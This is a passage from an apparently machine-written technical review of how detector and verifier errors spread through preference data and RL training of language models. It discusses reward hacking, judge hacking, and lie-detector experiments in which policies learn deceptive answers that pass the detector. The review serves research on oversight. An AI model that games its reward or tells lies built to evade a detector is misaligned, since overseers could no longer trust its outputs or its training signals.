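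*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a human check of its filter. The filter kept labels that two reward models confirmed and reversed labels that the models contradicted. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

### Where the responses come from

Responses from different models can differ in style, length and knowledge at once, and DPO can pick up any of these differences. Responses from a single policy are usually more alike. *Apertus 1.5* reports results from both approaches. One used a fixed set of pairs with responses from 24 models, and the other was an online version of DPO, in which the policy wrote new responses during training and a judge scored them as they were produced. An 8-billion-parameter model that started at 80.2 on an instruction-following test scored 80.0 after training on the fixed set and 86.1 after online training. The two versions used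 different judges, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole gap. For the 70-billion-parameter model, online training alone led to short and brittle answers, so the developers had to train it on the fixed set first.

In a mixed pool, a judge can also favor its own responses or those of related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges' preferences with human labels and with the preferences of six control judges. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10.0 points, and GPT-5 favored GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3. But judges don't always favor related models. GPT-4o-mini underrated the responses of an older GPT-4 model by 7.0 points.

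### Picking the best of many

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the detector overrates it. The highest-scoring response in a large group usually owes its place to both. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best score overstates the truth, on average:

overestimate = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. Suppose quality and the detector's error each have a standard deviation of one point, so that h² is 0.5 and σ is 1.41. The best of 4 responses then scores 1.46 points above average, and the best of 64 scores 3.31 points above it. In each case, half of the margin is a real difference in quality and half is the detector's overestimate.

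More responses still help in this example, because real quality rises along with the error. A blind spot can be much worse. Suppose 2% of responses have fault B and the detector scores them above all others. A group of N responses contains at least one such response with probability 1 − 0.98^N, so the chosen response has fault B for 10% of prompts with 5 responses each, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. If the developer picked at random among the responses the detector didn't flag, the share would be 2.2% for any group size.

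Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that with 64 responses, about half of all selections come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A benchmark that averages over all responses would barely register a defect there. They show that the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed:

- If the errors are normally distributed and equally large for good and bad responses, the average quality of the top-scoring response keeps rising with the number of responses.
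- If extreme errors are common enough, it eventually falls back to the average of all responses.
- If the errors are largest for bad responses, it can fall below that average.

In practice, Gui and colleagues rarely saw such failures. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt and answers that a program could check, and all the failures were in code generation. This is reassuring for small groups of responses on such tasks, but less so for faults that no program can check.

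Xiao and colleagues increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Policies trained on these pairs did not improve steadily as the number of responses grew, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. The main problem was the choice of rejected response. Using one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, instead of the lowest-scoring one, raised the win rate by about 3 points, while the chosen response could still be the highest-scoring one. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the highest-scoring of all the responses with the lowest-scoring of a random five. However, AlpacaEval 2 might not reveal when the reward model overrates the top responses, because its AI judge may favor the same superficial features.

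### How a slight skew becomes a strong preference

Formatting is one such feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every example with lists or bold text from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response contained a list and the rejected response was the same except without the list. They trained reward models on this mixture and tested them on 200 pairs whose two responses differed only in the list.

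| List-favoring pairs added | Reward model prefers the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was about 100 pairs. That was enough partly because the two responses in each pair differed only in the list, and the rest of the data contained no lists to contradict them. Ordinary data would probably weaken the effect.

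When the reward models picked the best and worst of five responses for DPO, the policy used more lists and bold text than before. This happened even with the reward model trained on the cleaned data, and online training increased the formatting further.

Deleting all pairs with formatting removed 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that has separate outputs for quality and formatting. Its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53.0%, and its accuracy on the same comparisons was 72.8%.

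In real data, the skew can be weak but widespread. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set for reward models. Annotators chose the structured response, such as a list, 65.5% of the time when only one response in the pair was structured, and chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

Turning scores into pairs can magnify such a skew. A reward model that learned the skew toward jargon exactly would give a response with jargon a 54.4% chance of being better than an otherwise equal response without it. A rule that always picks the higher score would then choose the response with jargon every time. The developer can avoid this by training on the probability itself or by picking the winner at random with that probability.

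To measure the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to make responses longer, more structured, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer. Three people compared each rewritten response with an unbiased version. Four reward models trained on the same dataset disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. They disagreed least about structure because people preferred structured responses about as much as the reward models did, so a strong preference for a feature is not always an error.

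AI judges had similar biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Some newer judges do better, at least on length. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer response 11.3 points more often than people did, while GPT-5 preferred it 3.7 points more often.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had one of the biases. The models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, where the correction went too far. A developer should therefore check each bias against human judgments before and after trying to remove it.

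### Labels from recorded rules

A preference label alone doesn't record why one response was preferred, which makes a systematic error hard to trace. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) splits the judgment into steps. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers fixed questions about the prompt and the response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the answers into verdicts such as "justified refusal", and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which response wins. If the verdicts tie or no rule applies, the pair gets no label. The system stores every step, so anyone can recompute a label without the language model.

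Lyu and Rahmani compared these labels with those from the same Llama model acting as an ordinary judge. The judge reversed 93 of the 443 pairs. They then trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels, five times each. The policy refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones when trained on labels from the recorded rules, and 45.6% when trained on the judge's labels. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts in both cases.

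The difference was consistent across the five runs, but the rule-based system had helped select the pairs, and nobody established which of the 93 conflicting labels were right.

Stored steps can still be wrong. Of 200 prompts that people had also annotated, Llama marked 43 as requesting step-by-step instructions when most annotators did not. On a sensitive topic, this error makes a refusal count as justified, and it affects every pair for that prompt. Llama also failed to answer the questions for eight prompts, all among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. Training data built this way could therefore lack examples of the most serious cases. Lyu and Rahmani could find both patterns because they recorded the steps.

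### Losses that discount suspect pairs

A developer can also keep doubtful pairs and change the loss. If labels flip at random at a rate ε, the robust DPO loss in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is

[ (1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss and the second term reverses the label. This has the same form as the correction by Natarajan and colleagues, with the same error rate in both directions. A single rate is enough because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that errors favoring the first or second position are equivalent, for training, to errors that are equally likely in both directions.

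The developer still has to know ε, and estimates vary widely. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 20% to 40% for modern preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports rates of 6.1% in one well-known dataset and 1.4% in another. It adds that errors tend to concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts, which a single rate can't capture.

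RE-PO estimates the reliability of each label during training. Let p be the probability that the current policy's preferences give to the label, and η the labeler's estimated overall reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

w = pη / [ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

The loss gives weight w to the label and 1 − w to its reverse. With η at 90%, the label gets a weight of 0.9 if the policy is neutral on it. If the policy gives the label a probability of 1%, the weight falls to 0.08 and training mostly follows the reversed label. Adding this method to DPO and three similar algorithms raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 points.

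The method of Cao and colleagues suits errors that contradict most of the data. When the invented detector prefers one response in a pair of a good answer and one with fault B, it wrongly prefers B 22% of the time. Those labels would lose weight as the policy learned from the other 78%. But in pairs of A and B, the labels favor B 171 times as often as A. As the policy learns this pattern, the labels that favor B rise in weight toward 1, and the few that favor A lose most of their weight.

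## Which detector errors fade in policy training and which grow

In DPO, the detector's errors are fixed once the developer builds the pairs, but in GRPO the mix of errors changes as the policy's answers change during training. Faults that the detector usually flags become rarer, while faults that it usually misses can stay as common or become more common.

### One error rate for all faults

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe this process with a single equation. Let p be the share of faulty answers that the policy gives to a prompt, and let the reward be 1 for an answer that the detector passes and 0 for one that it flags. If the invented detector has the teacher's error rates, it passes 97% of good answers and 13.5% of faulty ones, so J is 0.835. At p = 20%, a GRPO step works like this:

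1. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.803, and the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is 0.398.
2. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by σ. Good answers end up at +0.42 on average and faulty ones at −1.68. The gap between them is J/σ, or 2.10.
3. The gap lowers the log-odds of a faulty answer in proportion to p(1 − p) · J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the policy writes both kinds of answer equally often, because training works by comparing them.
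4. Converting the log-odds back into a share adds a second factor of p(1 − p).

The result is

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. The faulty share shrinks if J is above 0, drifts at random if J is 0, and grows if J is below 0. A small positive J slows training, but in this model it doesn't change where training ends.

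Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against tests, then randomly flipped the verdicts at fixed rates. They used no KL penalty, stopped after 1,410 steps and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| J | Good answers rejected | Faulty answers accepted | Solved after training |
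|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. Every noisy run was still behind clean training when it stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that with a KL penalty, noisy training never catches up, because the penalty halts p's decline at a level that depends on J.

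The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ, and the equation may explain why. When the policy solves 12.8% of problems, σ is 0.19 if the checker accepts no faulty answers and 0.44 if it accepts 70% of faulty answers. The first σ is lower because few answers earn a reward. Training is therefore about 2.3 times as fast with the first checker, at least at the start.

### A separate rate for each fault

The equation assumes that one pair of error rates holds for all outputs, so every faulty answer has the same chance of passing. The experiment met this assumption because the flips were random. The invented detector violates it by passing 5% of answers with fault A and 90% of those with fault B.

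At the start of training, answers pass 80.3% of the time on average. Answers with fault B pass more often than that, so GRPO gives them an average score of +0.24, compared with −1.89 for fault A, and training at first reinforces fault B. Fault B starts to become less common only when fault A is rare enough that the average pass rate rises above 90%.

With a KL penalty, there is a closed form for the best possible policy:

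final share of each kind ∝ starting share × exp(pass rate / β)

Rad and colleagues derive the same expression for a single training step with a KL limit. At β = 0.2, the weights are 0.80 × e^4.85 = 102.2 for good answers, 0.18 × e^0.25 = 0.23 for fault A, and 0.02 × e^4.5 = 1.80 for fault B. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the final shares.

| | Fault A | Fault B | All faults | B as a share of faults |
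|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 8.1% | 2.1% | 10.2% | 21% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 89% |
| β = 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | almost 100% |

At β = 0.2, the faulty share falls by 90%, but fault B falls by only 14% and now makes up nearly 90% of all faults. If the formula used a single pass rate of 13.5% for all faults, it would predict a final faulty share of 0.4%, about a fifth of the true figure. A smaller β eventually removes more of fault B, but a real training run may stop long before then, because the gap in pass rates that reduces B is only 0.07, compared with 0.92 for A.

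J also changes during training, even though the detector stays the same. At β = 0.2, the detector catches only 20% of the new policy's faulty answers, because most of them now have fault B. Its J has fallen from 0.84 to 0.17.

On the hard prompt from the DPO example, the policy starts with 90% fault A and 10% fault B. Fault B again becomes the more common fault, rising to 89% at β = 0.2.

Now suppose that the detector flags only 1% of answers with fault B but 3% of good answers. J for fault B alone is then −0.02, and the share of B grows to 2.7% at β = 0.2, 3.6% at β = 0.05 and 16% at β = 0.01. Without a KL penalty, it would eventually reach 100%. The equation with one error rate instead predicts that faults will disappear, because the overall J is still 0.83.

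The formula also assumes that the detector in effect draws a new verdict each time it sees an answer. Most detectors give the same answer the same verdict every time, so the policy can learn which faulty answers pass. Each answer then gets a weight of exp(1/β) if it passes and 1 if it doesn't. With a small β, the ideal policy is the original policy restricted to the answers that pass. Of the 1,000 answers in the invented example, 776 good ones pass, along with 9 that have fault A and 18 that have fault B. Faults then make up 3.4% of the new policy's answers, with fault B up from 2% to 2.2%, and lowering β further doesn't reduce either share.

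### When the share of accepted errors grows

In that idealized case, good answers and accepted errors keep their proportions, because both earn the same reward. In a real language model they usually don't, because a training step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this favors the accepted errors. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally come from an automatic check.) They assume a fixed detector that passes every good answer, and they divide answers into good ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. If q is the share of accepted errors among the answers that pass, q grows exactly when

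(s_err − s_good) · (s_good − s_rej) + q · ‖s_err − s_good‖² > 0

Each s is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises that group's log-probability fastest. The dot between the two brackets is a dot product, which is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart.

The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, reflects the accepted errors' own contribution to the reward. It is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q. The first term, which they call leakage, reflects what the policy learns from the difference between good and rejected answers. It is positive if a change that favors good answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over good answers. Suppose good answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors tend to be longer still. A policy that learns to write longer answers will then increase the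 share of accepted errors, even if there were hardly any at the start. If leakage is negative and large enough, the share shrinks.

The simplest policy chooses among three answers, one from each group, and has a separate adjustable parameter for each. For this policy, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so accepted errors grow relative to good answers only if they already make up more than half of the answers that pass. On the invented model's average prompt they make up 3.4%, so they would shrink relative to good answers. On a prompt that the model usually gets wrong, they could easily be the majority.

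As q grows, good answers become rarer unless the pass rate rises enough to compensate. For example, if the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the share of all answers that are good falls from 54% to 49%. A developer who watches only the reward sees an improvement, and Moya and colleagues prove that no amount of data from the same detector can distinguish it from a real one.

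The condition applies only to the current moment. The directions change as the policy learns, so accepted errors may grow for a while and then shrink. But if the directions stay the same, a larger q strengthens the second term and makes further growth more likely.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added systematic errors to a perfect checker to see how they affected training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a close variant of GRPO. With the perfect checker, both models improved from about 20% correct answers to about 90%.

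Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly slowed training, as did systematic false alarms, even extreme ones. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still improved at arithmetic.

Errors did lasting damage when the checker consistently accepted certain kinds of wrong answers. In one setting, it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all answers in a group earned the same reward and accuracy stopped rising. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range of accepted wrong answers, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The error rate before training therefore did not predict the outcome well.

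In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, and the outcome depended heavily on the word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, cites final accuracies of 64.3% for one word and 0.6% for another, compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and found that the outcome depended most on how common the phrase was before training and whether answers that contained it were better or worse than average.

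- If the phrase was common and its answers were worse than average, accuracy collapsed.
- If its answers were better than average, training usually spread the phrase and accuracy stalled, even when the phrase was rare at first.
- If the phrase was rare and its answers were worse than average, it usually died out and did little harm.

Fault B belongs to the last group on most prompts because it is rare and always worse than a good answer. This agrees with the closed form, in which fault B slowly declines as long as good answers pass more often than answers with fault B.

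### Why the noise experiments disagree

Several groups have tested how many wrong rewards a policy can tolerate, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level of noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found little loss with up to 30% of rewards wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same in most of their settings.

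| Experiment | Source of the wrong rewards | Same error each time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, coding | All verdicts for a group of answers flip at random | No | Within 1 point of clean training up to 20% noise, about 2 points below at 30% |
| Rahman and colleagues, math, science and graph puzzles | The model's most frequent wrong answer replaces the right one in the answer key | Yes | Close to clean training up to 30%; some settings get worse from 50%, others hold up to 70% |
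| Zhu and Kang, math | A wrong answer from the model replaces the right one in the answer key | Yes | 1.5 points lost at 10% noise, rising to 9.8 at 100% |

The noise in the coding experiment was unusually mild. Flipping every verdict in a group exactly reverses what GRPO learns from it, so 30% noise leaves 40% of the signal and no consistent push in a wrong direction, as with randomly flipped labels in the seed. The flips were also redrawn each time a problem came up again, so no error lasted.

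Flipping the verdicts on individual answers did more harm than flipping whole groups at the same rate. With 10% noise, flipping individual verdicts lowered the final score of Qwen3 8B by 2.1 points and that of GLM4 9B by 4.9. Flipping whole groups lowered Qwen's score by 0.1 points, and GLM4 scored slightly higher than with clean rewards. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting. Even the main results are uncertain, with a confidence interval at 20% noise that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues state that their artificial noise does not model persistent blind spots.

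Zhu and Kang used persistent errors, where a wrong answer in the key makes the checker reject the right answer and reward the wrong one every time. They started from an existing set of supposedly wrong answers and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the answers turned out to be correct. They argue that these mislabeled answers made the results of earlier studies too optimistic. After training with random numbers as the answer key, the model was 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before.

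They also tested natural errors. In a sample of 600 database questions with human-written answers, they found and corrected mistakes in 372. Models trained on the original answers were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the type of noise, since random flips do less harm than wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. This explains why Plesner and colleagues differ from Zhu and Kang, but it doesn't explain the result of Rahman and colleagues, whose noise also consisted of the model's own wrong answers. Rahman's team trained only on problems that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts, which may have helped. The disagreement may also be partly about wording, because one team considers a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise measurable and another might call it "close to clean".

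Noise tolerance also depends on the model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models tolerated 70% noise in math and science, while Llama models got worse once noise reached 50%. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with random flips in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. They also note that of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the field may have overestimated how much noise a typical model can tolerate.

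None of the answer-key experiments reproduces fault B. The policy may be able to write answers with fault B for many prompts, but a wrong key affects one problem and gives the policy no general way to benefit on others.

### When the reward comes from a learned judge

A learned judge has natural blind spots that the policy can use in this way. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school math problems. The reward was a language model's estimate of whether the solution was correct. This judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The starting J is measured at a threshold where each judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

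| Judge | J at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start and late in training | Policy's accuracy, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 16%, 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 | 27%, 86% | 33%, 25% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.37 | 43%, 99% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 45%, 99% | 33%, 9% |

Although all four judges started with a J well above zero, the policy moved toward wrong answers that the judge accepted, rather than improving steadily as a model with constant error rates would predict. Once a judge accepts 99% of wrong answers, its J can't be higher than 0.01, and it provides almost no useful training signal.

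None of the 12 combinations of judge and policy gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy at any point. As a control, Wang trained the same policies with the true answers as the reward. The policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points, while the smaller one showed no clear gain. The smaller policy's failure to improve may therefore not be due to the judges, but its large losses under the weaker judges are hard to explain any other way. The training also had no KL penalty to limit how far the policies moved from their starting models.

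This differs from the usual picture of overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues described in 2023. In their experiments, optimizing a learned reward first improved the true quality of the answers and then damaged it, so a developer could benefit by stopping before the decline. In Wang's experiments, true quality hardly improved, so stopping early would have helped little.

### Rubric rewards with a weak and a strong verifier

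In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how accepted errors grew in a more realistic setting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on open-ended medical and science questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it credited.

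The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies served as the reference. Before training, the verifiers compared with the panel's majority as follows, in percent of all judgments:

| Verifier and field | Agreed with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
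| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so they probably undercounted the wrong credits.

With the weak verifier, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the weak verifier started with about twice as many wrongly credited criteria as the strong one. Over all the runs, it produced about seven times as many wrong credits. The wrong share also rose by about 25 points with larger policies of 14 and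 32 billion parameters.

The kinds of wrong credit hardly changed during training, and their proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers. Training mostly produced more of the errors already present at the start. A stronger verifier built the same way may therefore make a given kind of error less often without eliminating it.

The panel also consists of language models and could share errors with the verifiers, so the team checked the medical runs on HealthBench, a separate benchmark. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This decline was not visible in the weak verifier's reward, which kept rising after the benchmark score began to fall. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the last check, where it scored 0.316.

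A better verifier also can't correct what the rubric leaves out. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 78.4% of prompts, judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong verifier. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but these judges rated them lower on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance.

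## Two pipelines tested from seed to policy

Few experiments follow a detector's errors from a labeled seed to a finished policy. Two that do are by Cundy and Gleave and by Prasad and colleagues. Both use probes on a language model's activations, but Cundy and Gleave knew the correct label for every example, while Prasad and colleagues took their seed labels from an AI teacher.

### A lie detector that helps to label preference pairs

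Cundy and Gleave, of the research organization FAR.AI, used frontier models to write DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. In each one, an AI assistant has background information, and a user asks about an awkward part of it. For instance, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the background information shows that an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. Each example has two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the background information.

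The models wrote the lie deliberately, so the seed had ground-truth labels and nobody had to judge which answer was the lie. The study therefore isolates the detector's errors from those a teacher would add.

The seed was 5% of the dataset, with 2,925 examples to train the detector and 325 to set its threshold. The detector is a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the middle layer and the last token of the answer. Its AUC is 0.993. It catches about 68% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%. Catching more than 99% requires a false-alarm rate above 10%.

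The detector then helped to label another 58,500 pairs. The setup imitates a developer with cheap labelers, who tend to prefer a lie unless warned about it, and expensive labelers, who recognize lies but see only the answers the detector flags. Fixed rewards stand in for both groups: 2 for a lie the detector misses, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie it catches. The lie becomes the chosen response with probability σ(reward of the lie − reward of the truth), where σ is again the logistic function. This gives 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for a caught lie, which does not follow from their formula.) A false alarm wastes an expensive check but leaves the reward unchanged, so only misses distort the labels.

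If the detector catches 70% of lies, lies win 30% of the pairs. The average reward for lying is then 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, compared with 1 for telling the truth. A policy that couldn't predict which lies pass would earn more by being truthful at any detection rate above one third, but a policy that can predict this earns 2 for each lie, whatever the detection rate, because it tells only those that pass.

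### What GRPO and DPO learned from the same labels

Cundy and Gleave trained one set of policies with DPO directly on the pairs. For GRPO, they trained a reward model on the pairs, then used it to score eight answers the policy wrote to each prompt. The lie detector never scored the policy's answers during training. GPT-4o judged the finished policies, and its judgments agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

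Three of the policies illustrate the range of results. Before training, the original model lied in 22% of its answers.

| Training method | Lies caught when labeling | Answers that are lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, policies were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, but they switched abruptly to lying in more than 85% of their answers once it caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75%. Nearly all of these lies passed the detector at the threshold used for labeling. The switching point is uncertain, since an appendix to the same paper puts it nearer 60%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as detection got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates.

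The KL penalty strongly affected GRPO when the detector was mediocre. At 68% detection and a β below 0.05, about 90% of the policy's answers were undetected lies, but raising β brought deception down toward zero. At 91% detection, β mattered much less. The penalty can keep the policy honest only if the reference model is mostly honest, as it was here. DPO policies lied in fewer than 10% of their answers at about 90% detection, even with a very small β.

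Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between the methods to exploration. A GRPO policy gets direct feedback on which of its lies earn a high score. A DPO policy sees only one lie and one truthful answer per prompt, so it can learn how often lies win overall but has trouble learning which lies win. The figures in the table fit this account. At 82% detection, lies win 23% of the pairs, and the DPO policy lied in 15% of its answers. At 57% detection, lies win 38% of the pairs, yet the GRPO policy lied in 93% of its answers.

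The reward model also contributes. If the detector catches nearly every lie, the pairs contain few missed lies, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn to recognize them. To test this, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the exact reward values. It recognized about 35% of missed lies at a detection rate of 88%, and about 55% at a detection rate of 70%. Over the same range, the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's improvement alone explains this jump. The condition that Moya and colleagues derived may help explain it, since accepted errors can reinforce themselves once they make up enough of the rewarded answers.

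Finding lies for the seed can cost more than checking the detector's flags. Cundy and Gleave work through a case with 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies. A developer who wants about 3,000 lies in the seed has to pay for 30,000 expensive labels, while checking the flagged answers takes another 10,680. A seed with 300 lies cuts the total from 40,680 labels to 18,000. With the smaller seed, the detector can still catch 80% of lies, but its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%.

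### Larger models and unfamiliar lies

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same organization, repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. The study used CISPO, a variant of GRPO, and adjusted the KL penalty so that every policy moved about equally far from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest.

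It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is due to better oversight. Before any of this training, the smallest models lied in about 80% of their answers and the largest in fewer than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that, in most of their settings, the honesty of the reference model mattered about as much as how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies. At detection rates of 80% or lower, that preference was stronger in larger reward models. The result for the largest model also comes from a single run.

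The detector did worse on text that differed from its seed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on DolusChat, whose answers come from frontier models. When they applied it to answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones when set to catch a high share of lies. Detectors trained on MASK, another dataset about lying, had false-alarm rates above 30% on DolusChat with Qwen models when set to catch 90% of lies.

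More worryingly, the detectors were at or near chance on lies that the models told spontaneously, although they separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. The sample of spontaneous lies was small, but developers often fill a seed with faults that they have prompted a model to commit, and this result suggests that a detector trained on such a seed can miss the faults that occur in practice.

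The final judge's results depended on its instructions. GPT-4o classified 23.5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers as deceptive with the original study's instructions, and 30.0% with stricter instructions that also counted omissions of important details. A person who reviewed the disagreements sided with the stricter version more often, and its advantage was largest for answers from a trained policy. The original study may therefore have undercounted lies, and more so after training than before.

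Both studies also tried a version that needs no expensive labelers after the seed and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it is truthful. Cundy and Gleave found that this worked about as well as the full method at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but that deception rose again above 90%, where false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw no such rise. With at least 90% detection, undetected lies settled at roughly 10% to 20% of answers. In a separate test with a false-alarm rate of up to about 50%, this version did no worse than the full method. False alarms thus seem to do less harm than misses, as they did in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

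### Probes that reward corrections

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards.

Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, the model to be improved, first wrote long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted about 5 million claims from 76,849 answers and checked each claim twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Gemini found 65.5% of the claims supported and 22.9% unsupported.

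Gemma then kept, corrected or withdrew each unsupported claim. Gemini graded about 660,000 of the corrections and withdrawals. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of the withdrawals retracted the right claim.

This seed is not small, but policy training used far more judgments, 11.8 million over 360 steps of 32,768 responses each.

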